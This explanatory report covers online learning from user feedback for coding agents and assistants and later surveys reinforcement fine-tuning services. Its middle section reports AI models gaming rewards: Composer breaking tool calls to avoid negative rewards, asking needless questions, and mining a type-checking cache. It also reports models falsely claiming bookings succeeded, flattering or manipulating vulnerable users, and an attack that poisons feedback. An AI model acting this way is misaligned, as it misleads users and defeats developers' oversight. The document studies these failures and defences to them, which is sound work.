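The unified model is now available to paying Copilot users, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026). Some users wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted more, so GitHub added low, medium and high settings for how readily the model makes suggestions. In *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) describe how one model learned all three settings from examples of smaller and larger edits. A short label in the prompt selects the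 setting. In terms of Cursor's reward, these users have different thresholds t, so a single value learned from everyone's clicks would suit only some of them.

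## Online learning from live agent sessions

A programmer accepts or rejects a code completion within seconds, and the reaction concerns only a few lines. An agent may run dozens of commands and edit many files before the user responds, so it is much harder to tell which action the response is about. Cursor nevertheless trains Composer on live sessions, with a method similar to the one it uses for Tab. Jackson and colleagues described the method in March 2026.

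### One five-hour cycle

A cycle starts when Cursor deploys a checkpoint of Composer behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns the responses into rewards, and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can update Composer several times a day.

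The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy, but it wastes computing power. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training is "pretty inefficient" because each update needs a very large batch of data and the GPUs are idle for long periods. In simulation, Composer 2 took a training step every 5 to 15 minutes. If a live cycle contains a single update, simulated training makes 20 to 60 updates in the same time.

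The regression tests could also miss small losses. A drop of 0.1 points per cycle would be too small to notice, but at almost five cycles a day it would add up to about 5 points in ten days. Comparing each checkpoint with a much older one would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this.

### The A/B results

Jackson and colleagues report three changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

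| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post leaves out the sample sizes, the uncertainty, the length of the tests, the original rates and the reward formula. Cassano also declined to describe the reward in the interview.

Chance is probably not the main problem. If 20% of sessions originally led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 19.4%. Roughly 31,000 independent sessions in each group would be enough to make the difference statistically significant, and a product as widely used as Cursor can collect that many quickly.

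A bigger weakness is that the first two measures closely resemble the feedback Composer learns from. They could improve because the model does better work, or because it has learned to avoid whatever triggers a negative reward. Users may also complain less simply because they wait less. Blind code reviews, or a count of bugs found a month later, would be more independent evidence. The results suggest that the loop slightly improves its own measures.

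### One live attempt and many simulated ones

In simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same prompt 16 or 128 times, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided computing infrastructure for Composer, explains in the same interview. With G attempts at one prompt, the advantage of attempt j is

Aⱼ = Rⱼ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

where R is the reward. A live user makes a request once and gets one attempt, so there is no group to average over. The developer has to subtract some other estimate of the expected reward, and the simplest is the average over all sessions.

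Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average reward is 0.6.

| Attempt | Advantage compared with the same prompt | Advantage compared with all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy request | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Failure on an easy request | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Success on a hard request | +0.7 | +0.4 |
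| Failure on a hard request | −0.3 | −0.6 |

In the last column, the model gets too much credit for routine successes and too little for solving hard problems. These errors cancel out over many sessions, but they add noise. The variance of the advantage is 0.24, versus 0.15 when attempts at the same prompt are compared, so live training would need about 60% more attempts for an equally precise update. Differences between users add more noise, since some people complain about work that others would accept.

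One way to reduce the noise is to use a critic, a second model that predicts the reward from the request, so that the trainer can subtract a different estimate for each task. RLinf's open-source system for code completions does not use a critic. It uses the reward directly and limits how far any one update can move the model. The extra noise remains, but the limit prevents the worst updates.

With one live attempt per request, 1,600 attempts cover 1,600 real requests, compared with only 100 prompts if each needs 16 attempts. However, customers experience every failed experiment, and a strange rollout that would only waste some computing time in simulation may put someone off the product.

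The model has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't keep using a bad agent and so won't supply any feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the "cherry on top", and Cassano says Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation and uses live sessions only to improve a model it is already happy to ship.

### Feedback that arrives late

Users currently respond to Composer's edits within an hour, which fits into a five-hour cycle. But some of the most useful evidence takes much longer to arrive. If Cursor waited two weeks to see whether code survived, it could deploy 67 newer checkpoints in the meantime, and the data would be far off-policy.

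A developer can avoid this by measuring persistence over a few hours instead, but the model then gets full credit for code that seems fine at first and breaks the following week. There is no obvious way to combine fresh data with a long measurement period, although a developer could use the long-term results to check whether the short-term reward predicts them.

Longer tasks make the conflict worse. Cassano says Cursor has been shortening its cycle for stability while it works out the right settings, but will have to lengthen it as the agent's tasks get longer. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor lists making better use of longer-term training signals as future work.

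### Dividing the reward

Even a quick and accurate user reaction doesn't identify which action caused it. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, and the user is happy with the result. A simple policy gradient gives all 200 calls the same positive advantage, so the bad call also becomes slightly more likely.

Training corrects a mistake only if sessions with the mistake receive lower rewards on average. If the mistake lowers the success rate from 60% to 59%, detecting the difference would take about 18,000 sessions with the mistake and as many without it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as sessions get longer.

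Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more direct method. Cursor picks the message where the model went wrong and writes a short hint about what it should have done. If the mistake involved a missing tool, the hint lists the available tools. Cursor inserts the hint just before the faulty message and runs the same model again to see how its probabilities change. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student.

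Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, for that turn only. Cursor doesn't publish the exact loss, but a standard form is

L = Σᵢ KL( π_θ(· | c, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π_T(· | c, h, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

where c is the original context, h is the hint, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the message before token i, and the sum covers the tokens of the faulty message. The teacher π_T stays fixed during the update. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

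Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 60% and a valid one 40%, while the teacher, with the reminder in its context, gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is 1.14. If training brings the student to 10% and 90%, the divergence falls to 0.02. The model now usually picks the valid tool without a reminder, and this loss was not applied to the other 199 calls. The ordinary reward for the whole rollout still applies.

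Cursor reports using hints to train Composer 2.5 on a range of behaviours, from coding style to how the model communicates. The training run took place in simulated environments, not live user sessions. Cursor doesn't compare the model with one trained without hints.

Kara and Ersoy (2026) made such a comparison in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, though with a problem-solving model rather than an agent with users. They trained the model with a right-or-wrong reward, with the reference solution as extra context for the teacher, or with a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning. The critique beat the reward by 16.1 points and the reference solution by 5.3. It changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed and left correct steps alone. This supports the idea behind Cursor's hints, that feedback works better when it is tied to where the model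 went wrong.

A live user's correction could supply the same kind of hint. In the invoice session, the user repeated at 10:06 that the year should come first. A trainer could insert this as a hint before the agent's first edit and train the model only on the tokens that format the date. The user's next message, which changed the file format, should not become a hint, because training on it would teach the model to write Excel files for people who ask for CSV.

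### Learning from the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that turns users' replies into both scores and hints. The user's agent runs on their own computer and sends its model calls to a server, which also trains the model. The system uses the user's next message, or the next result from a tool, to judge the action before it.

A judging model scores each action +1, −1 or 0 several times, based on the response to it, and the majority score becomes the reward. The judge also checks whether the response contains a correction that could serve as a hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint, while a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first produces both. Every turn the judge assesses gets a score and only some get a hint, but a hint carries information about individual tokens.

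The system serves the model, judges responses and updates the weights at the same time, so users don't wait for training. It also doesn't train on the agent's background calls.

Hints can destabilise training. If a hint shifts the teacher towards a completely different answer, the gap between teacher and student becomes extreme for some tokens. Wang and colleagues generate several candidate hints and choose the one that makes the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. They also cap the gap, so that in the main experiment a token counts as at most about 2.7 times more or less likely with the hint.

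They tested this with three simulated users of the OpenClaw assistant. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!". None of them mentioned these preferences in their opening message. The table shows how many sessions it took before the model's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row, averaged over five trials with a 4-billion-parameter model.

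| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints was clearly better than using either alone. With a separate model for each user, however, the combination was no faster than a memory tool, which stores the preference as text and leaves the weights unchanged. Memory tools make every prompt longer, but the user can read and delete what they store. A memory tool seems like the better choice for one person's formatting preferences.

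The shared model learned faster, which Wang and colleagues attribute to links between the three goals. Learning from all three users' sessions may also have helped. The preferences applied to different tasks, so they never conflicted. If one user wanted bold headings in homework answers and another hated them, a single model could not satisfy both without information about who was asking.

The choice of hint mattered as much as the use of hints. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method needed 12.5 sessions, compared with 15.8 for scores alone and 16.1 for random hints. A live system that writes poor hints could therefore do worse than one that writes none.

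Wang and colleagues also used the judge in ordinary training environments to assign credit to individual steps. The judge scored each step from the environment's response, with no user involved, and its scores were added to the reward for the final outcome. This raised results from 0.19 to 0.25 on competition maths with tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 on graphical interface tasks, although the model had trained on the interface tasks.

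### Real conversations

Simulated users with one simple preference are much more consistent than real users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* provides some evidence from real people. It uses the token-by-token comparison described earlier, which needs no judge or separate hint.

The training data were 14,000 conversations from WildChat, which contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. In one run the conversations came from a subset selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. In the other they were a random sample. These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model on tests of general chat quality, exact instruction-following, and hard problems, mostly in maths and coding:

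| Training data | Chat quality | Instruction-following | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Conversations selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

The gains were modest, and selection accounted for a good part of them. A smaller model improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on chat quality but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard problems. Imitating the logged answers was far worse and cut the smaller model's chat score to 18.9, partly because the answers came from older models and users had often been unhappy with them.

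Irrelevant messages also have little effect on the model with this method. When a user asked for an email and then moved on to an unrelated sum, the token scores were close to zero, so the model barely changed. This is useful in live sessions, where many follow-ups are new requests.

These conversations are logs of chats with other companies' models, so the data were off-policy and contained none of the long tool use that makes agent sessions difficult. The tests of continual learning again used simulated users. After 50 interactions, a judging model favoured the updated model's answers over the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model's style soon reversed too. Learning this quickly is useful for personalisation, but a few dozen misleading messages could do damage.

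Later work has made the feedback more specific to each turn. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher separate extra information for every turn of an agent's rollout, so the model can learn from failed attempts without needing a correct action for each step. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user that writes out its thoughts along with its reply. Another model turns both into a coaching note for the teacher, and training still uses the usual task reward. The simulated user's thoughts are easy to record, but a model generates them, so they may not match what a real person would think.

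This research shows that follow-up messages contain a usable training signal, but not that an agent gets better at long tasks when real users supply that signal live. Cursor's small A/B gains are more direct evidence on that point, though many details are missing.

### After the sale to SpaceX

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in the same week that the two companies released Grok 4.6, according to Cursor. By the end of November 2026, the product had been renamed Grok Build but kept its agent harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

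Cursor's announcements of its Grok models don't mention live training. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on a large body of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents, followed by reinforcement learning in environments that groups of agents built. *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists further training on selected data, imitation of filtered rollouts from Grok 4.5, and reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. *Introducing Grok 4.7* adds a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

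This is only weak evidence that Cursor has stopped live training. The announcements are short, and the one for Composer 2.5 doesn't mention live training either. When Cursor released Grok 4.5, it also said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size, so the five-hour loop may continue with those models. The loop would suit them better than the latest Grok models, because a task that runs for many hours can outlast the checkpoint that started it.

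Other developers have described more limited uses of live feedback. GitHub uses reactions to its code suggestions to calibrate a grader. RLinf's developers said in October 2025 that they were preparing their completion system for tests in real products.

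## How models and users can exploit live feedback

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In live training, the flaw can be in the reward formula, in the software that collects users' reactions, or in the users' own judgement. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned during live training to avoid a negative reward without doing better work.

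### Broken tool calls

At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model has a chance p of succeeding. The expected reward for trying is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is −0.4 when p is 30%. Breaking the call gets the example discarded, which amounts to a reward of 0, so it is better than trying whenever p is below 50%.

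| Chance of success | Try the task | Break the call, example discarded | Break the call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, as in the last column. Trying a task is then better than making a broken call whenever the model has some chance of solving it.

Training made failed attempts less probable, and since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, the broken calls became more probable even though no update rewarded them directly. The problem gets worse if the trainer subtracts the average reward. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, the average is 0.6, and a discarded example is treated like a session with average reward. The model then does better by breaking the call on any task where its chance of success is below 80%.

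Discarding data is safe only if the model can't influence which data go missing, for example when a server fails at random. Kuaishou could leave failed tool calls out of KAT-Coder's imitation training because the recordings were fixed and no reward depended on them.

### Questions instead of edits

Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate falls steeply if nobody corrects this. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, but don't give the new formula.

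Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't count every question as a failure. One solution is to reward a question according to how the task turns out, minus a small penalty, say 0.1, for taking the user's time. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and an ambiguous request has a 30% chance of success without a question and 80% with one. Editing immediately then earns −0.4 on average, while asking first earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the request is clear and the chance of success is 80% either way, editing immediately earns 0.6 and asking first earns 0.5. The model should then ask only when the answer helps enough to outweigh the penalty, provided that the trainer can connect a question to an outcome several turns later.

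A model can also raise its edit persistence by asking needless questions. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits for 70 easy requests and 30% of the edits for 30 hard ones. A model that makes one edit per request has 72 of its 100 edits kept. If it asks questions instead of attempting the hard requests, persistence rises from 72% to 90%, but users keep only 63 edits. A completion model can likewise raise its accept rate by skipping hard cases. Composer 1.5's 2.28% gain in edit persistence would therefore be more convincing if Jackson and colleagues had also reported the editing rate in those A/B tests.

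### Approval without benefit

Even if the reward counts every outcome, users may approve of answers that don't help them. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

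The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

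None of OpenAI's checks before the launch measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reaction.

A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown with simulated users that this kind of training could produce much worse behaviour. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, which talked to users who wanted support with a problem such as gambling, advice on a risky choice, help with a booking, or answers to political questions. Language models played the users and rated the conversations. The model was trained on the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs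 up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then held new conversations for the next round of training.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error. It also learned to encourage addictions and to agree with extreme political views.

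Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the support conversations "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved well with the rest. The gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent, but the model also learned to target gameable users when the only difference was whether the user liked red or blue. In another test, half the users were gameable and nothing in the opening message distinguished them, so the model had to identify them from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

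These experiments show that a model can learn from users' feedback to manipulate them, but not how often this would happen in a real product. Later work with real users found milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's AI assistant, where users can react to a reply with a heart. They trained a second model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

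| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so turn after turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, the highest weight produced about 280 extra hearts per million replies, along with about 21,000 extra replies containing "bye".

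A measure that correlates with good work in ordinary data can stop doing so once a model trains on it. Hearts had looked like a sensible measure because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant a week later, and hearts generally correlated with helpfulness.

Ratings of Claude show a related problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But they gave ratings well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, which suggests that they penalised only the harm they recognised.

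Such conversations are uncommon, and the most frequent severe form appears in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced harmful answers nor increased them much. A preference model may therefore be safer than raw ratings, but this one gave little protection against harmful answers.

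People may also dislike an accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested whether it stuck to correct answers when a user pushed back. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic. Across two studies, 398 participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the default and sycophantic versions about the same, so a trainer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to avoid sycophancy.

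Many people choose a flattering assistant when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

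### What real users notice

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder for a model to succeed at. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempted hack effectively shows developers a flaw to fix.

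The argument depends on that "if", and users' reactions alone did not correct either of Composer's hacks. The broken tool calls probably annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Monitoring exposed the needless questions.

Users also have to notice a failure before they can react to it. Suppose a model can't finish a task and earns −1 if it honestly says so. A false claim of success earns +1 if the user believes it and −1 if the user notices, so its expected reward is 1 − 2d, where d is the chance that the user notices. Even if 90% of users notice, the false claim earns −0.8 on average, which is more than the honest report earns. If the developer instead gives honest reports a reward of 0, the false claim earns more only when fewer than half of users notice.

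In coding, the chance that a user notices a defect varies greatly. A missing library causes an error as soon as the user runs the program, but the user in the invoice session never discovered that refunded invoices were missing. In SWE-chat, users kept more of the agent's code in the kind of session that produced more security flaws. Cursor's argument is therefore strong only for defects that users are likely to notice.

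*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users notice flattery and object to it, while others value the validation. A reward averaged over both groups could either encourage or discourage flattery.

Research on recommendation systems gives some support to Cursor's view. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that learning directly from users' reactions leads to less reward hacking than learning from a model that predicts those reactions. In A/B tests, direct feedback raised watch time by 0.61% and the predictive model raised it by 0.54%. But watch time is close to what the system was trained on, so the result doesn't show that viewers were better off.

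Models can also exploit simulated tasks, though in different ways. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a codebase, and Composer had to write it again and pass the original tests. Cursor reports that Composer once found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs and output. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode (the compiled form of a program) to reconstruct the interface of another company's software.

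Live training avoids this kind of cheating because real requests rarely have a hidden answer to find, and a user who had really lost a function would be glad if Composer recovered it from a cache. But Cursor found both shortcuts by using AI agents to monitor the training, so cheating in simulation can be caught too. It is also easier to fix there, because the developer can delete the cache and run the task again. In live training, customers have already experienced the hack by the time the developer finds it.

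### Users who poison the feedback

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one person with an ordinary account could change a model's answers for everyone. The attacker can steer the model towards a particular output and then approve it, despite being unable to write the training examples.

Researchers trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of which came from an attacker. On multiple-choice questions, the model endorsed a false claim about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. In open-ended coding tasks, 60% of its solutions contained a security flaw that the attacker had promoted. Its general knowledge score hardly changed, so an ordinary regression test would probably have missed the attack.

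Adding more honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial news story 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't cancel them out. If so, having many users offers less protection than it seems to.

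The attack was much weaker on open-ended factual questions. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers repeated the false claim. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it. That is worrying for makers of coding tools, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test a commercial system or an agent in live training. Composer's feedback is also harder to fake than a thumbs up, since an attacker would have to run coding sessions and keep the bad code, although software could automate this.

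### Defences

Cursor's fix for broken calls applies more widely. Every session needs a score, including those that crash, time out or end when the user leaves. If a developer can't score some sessions, it should track their share of the total, because a sudden rise may mean that the model has learned to avoid being graded.

A developer can also limit how much any one account contributes. If an attack needs 100 examples and each account can supply at most two per update, the attacker needs 50 accounts. This makes the attack harder but doesn't stop someone who can create accounts automatically, so the developer may also need to give new or suspicious accounts less weight. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies a complementary defence, which makes the training method less sensitive to deliberately reversed ratings. Neither approach helps with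 the gameable 2% of users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, because those users are genuine and give an ordinary amount of feedback.

Another defence is to limit how far the model can move from an earlier version. The usual method maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward, π is the new policy, π_ref is the earlier version and β sets the strength of the limit. At the optimum, each action's probability is proportional to π_ref(a) · e^(R(a)/β). Suppose a hack starts with a probability of 1% and earns 1 point more than anything else. With β = 1, its probability rises to 2.7%, but with β = 0.2 it rises to 60%.

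The choice of earlier version matters as much as β. If each update measures the change from the latest checkpoint, the increases compound, and five full updates with β = 1 also bring the hack to 60%. At one update every five hours, that takes about a day. Measuring from a fixed older version prevents this but also limits real improvements. Han and colleagues used such a penalty, but the model still learned to say "bye" too often, so they also had to keep the weight on hearts low. They suggest a future version could reward hearts only when a separate model rates the reply as helpful.

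Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data can have side effects. When Williams and colleagues did this with a language model, the model they were training for the booking task stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the support conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

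Developers should therefore keep some measures out of the reward and use them to detect when the reward has gone wrong. Composer's editing rate and the share of replies containing "bye" both exposed such problems. Blind code reviews and later bug counts could also reveal faults that users missed. A developer who adds one of these measures to the reward needs a different one for checking.

The last defence is a regression gate, such as the tests that every new version of Composer must pass before Cursor deploys it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its gate and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests look good. But a gate can catch only the problems it tests for. Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from users of whom 2% were gameable, and it scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity,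 which didn't include the kind of user it had learned to manipulate. A gate for live training should therefore use conversations like the ones in the training data and report results separately for different groups of users.

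## Reinforcement fine-tuning for a single customer

Few organisations have enough users to train a model on live reactions, but many can define good work for one of their own tasks. Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training of an existing model with a reward defined for one task or customer. The customer supplies the verifier, which OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* calls a "grader". Quite different solutions can earn the full reward because the model isn't trained to imitate a fixed answer.

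### From a business task to a tuned model

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to compare suppliers' invoices with its purchase orders, then approve each invoice or name the discrepancy. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a suitable task is clear and has verifiable answers. This task qualifies because accountants have already made these decisions for thousands of past invoices.

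The agent needs the order database and the email archive. The wholesaler connects it to copies of both, so a failed attempt can't approve a real payment.

The obvious grader gives 1 for matching the accountant's decision and 0 otherwise. But if 95% of past invoices were fine, an agent that approves everything averages 0.95 without opening the database. The wholesaler can prevent this by choosing training tasks so that half contain a discrepancy.

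Before any rollouts start, the customer and the training provider have to agree where the data may go. Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, divides the work between them. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions, which generate tokens, compute gradients, update the weights and save the training state. The customer's program calls these functions and handles the data, the tools and the rewards. But the model runs on GPUs that Thinking Machines manages, so the customer still has to send the text of every invoice the model reads to those GPUs. Thinking Machines promises never to train on customers' content.

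The wholesaler then tests the model on invoices kept out of training. These should include the most recent months and some suppliers absent from the training data, because invoices from the same supplier look alike. The test also has to be large enough, because with 100 tasks and success rates near 50%, a difference of up to 14 points between two agents could easily be chance.

If the tuned model does better, the wholesaler can deploy it. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes a cycle for doing this in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Developers compare each candidate with the version customers are using, and the better one becomes the baseline for the next round. Foundry never changes a live agent automatically in this cycle.

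### Who holds the data, the weights and the grader

OpenAI, which helped popularise reinforcement fine-tuning, is ending its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed the platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model available for reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, and recommended a general model as the replacement.

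Other companies have been expanding their services:

| Service | Data | Weights | Grader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sent to OpenAI | Held by OpenAI | Defined by the customer | Winding down |
| Amazon Nova Forge | The customer's, mixed with Amazon's own training data | Private to the customer, but usable only on Amazon's platform | Can run on the customer's systems | Available since December 2025 |
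| Microsoft Frontier Tuning | Inside the customer's compliance boundary | Inside the same boundary | Criteria set by the customer, with help from Microsoft's engineers | Private preview announced in June 2026 |
| Mistral Forge | The customer's, on its own infrastructure if it wishes | Under the customer's control | The customer's internal evaluations | Launched in March 2026 |
| Tinker | Controlled by the customer, processed on Tinker's GPUs | Checkpoints stored by Tinker | The customer's own code | Available |
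| Applied Compute | Public code, in the case of SWE-check | Not disclosed for SWE-check | Designed with the customer | Custom projects |

In *Frontier Tuning* (2026), Microsoft promises that only people with access to the training data can use a model trained on it. This restriction matters because a model may repeat what it learned from a confidential file.

Amazon's arrangement keeps the grader private but ties the customer to Amazon. According to AWS's *Reinforcement Learning*, a customer can run the scoring on its own systems, and can coordinate whole multi-turn rollouts there if scoring takes longer than 15 minutes. But the software company WorkOS reports that Amazon doesn't hand over the model's weights. A customer that leaves would therefore have to train another model.

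Amazon also offers a simpler service through Bedrock, its platform for running models, which it says can train on a customer's existing API logs. In February 2026 Amazon extended the service from its own Nova models to open-weight models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen. Microsoft's newest addition, Programmed Training, is closer to Tinker because the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the GPUs. It has been in public preview since November 2026. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar service for open models, in which the customer owns the trained model.

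The vendors' results are hard to interpret. Amazon claims that reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock improves accuracy by 66% on average over the base model, but a fairer comparison would be with the same model after careful prompting. Microsoft reports in a post that its human resources department raised successful task completion from 13% to 87% with Frontier Tuning, but doesn't give the number of tasks. Frontier Tuning also changes the harness and gives the agent more company knowledge, so the new weights may account for only part of the gain.

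### SWE-check

The best-documented case is SWE-check, an agent in Cognition's Windsurf editor that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. Cognition built it with Applied Compute, which trains models for other companies. Both companies benefit if the project looks good, but they published much more about the method than most vendors do.

Cognition first tried existing models in the SWE-check harness. Only Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough to ship, but it was too slow and expensive for a tool that programmers call with a keyboard shortcut, according to Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026). Cognition and Applied Compute therefore trained a smaller open model for this one task.

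The training tasks come from public code, where commits that introduced bugs were matched with the later changes that fixed them. In one commit to the open-source project Goose, the code held a lock while waiting for a function that might need the same lock, so the program could hang. In training, the agent gets the code as it was at that commit, reports any bugs with proposed fixes, and earns a reward for matching the known ones. A report of a real bug that nobody ever fixed would count as a false alarm.

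The training sandbox had a copy of Windsurf's tools. When Cognition's staff tried an early version of the model, it kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition, but it had no efficient tool for doing so. The companies added one to both Windsurf and the sandbox, then retrained the model. They used no code from Windsurf's customers.

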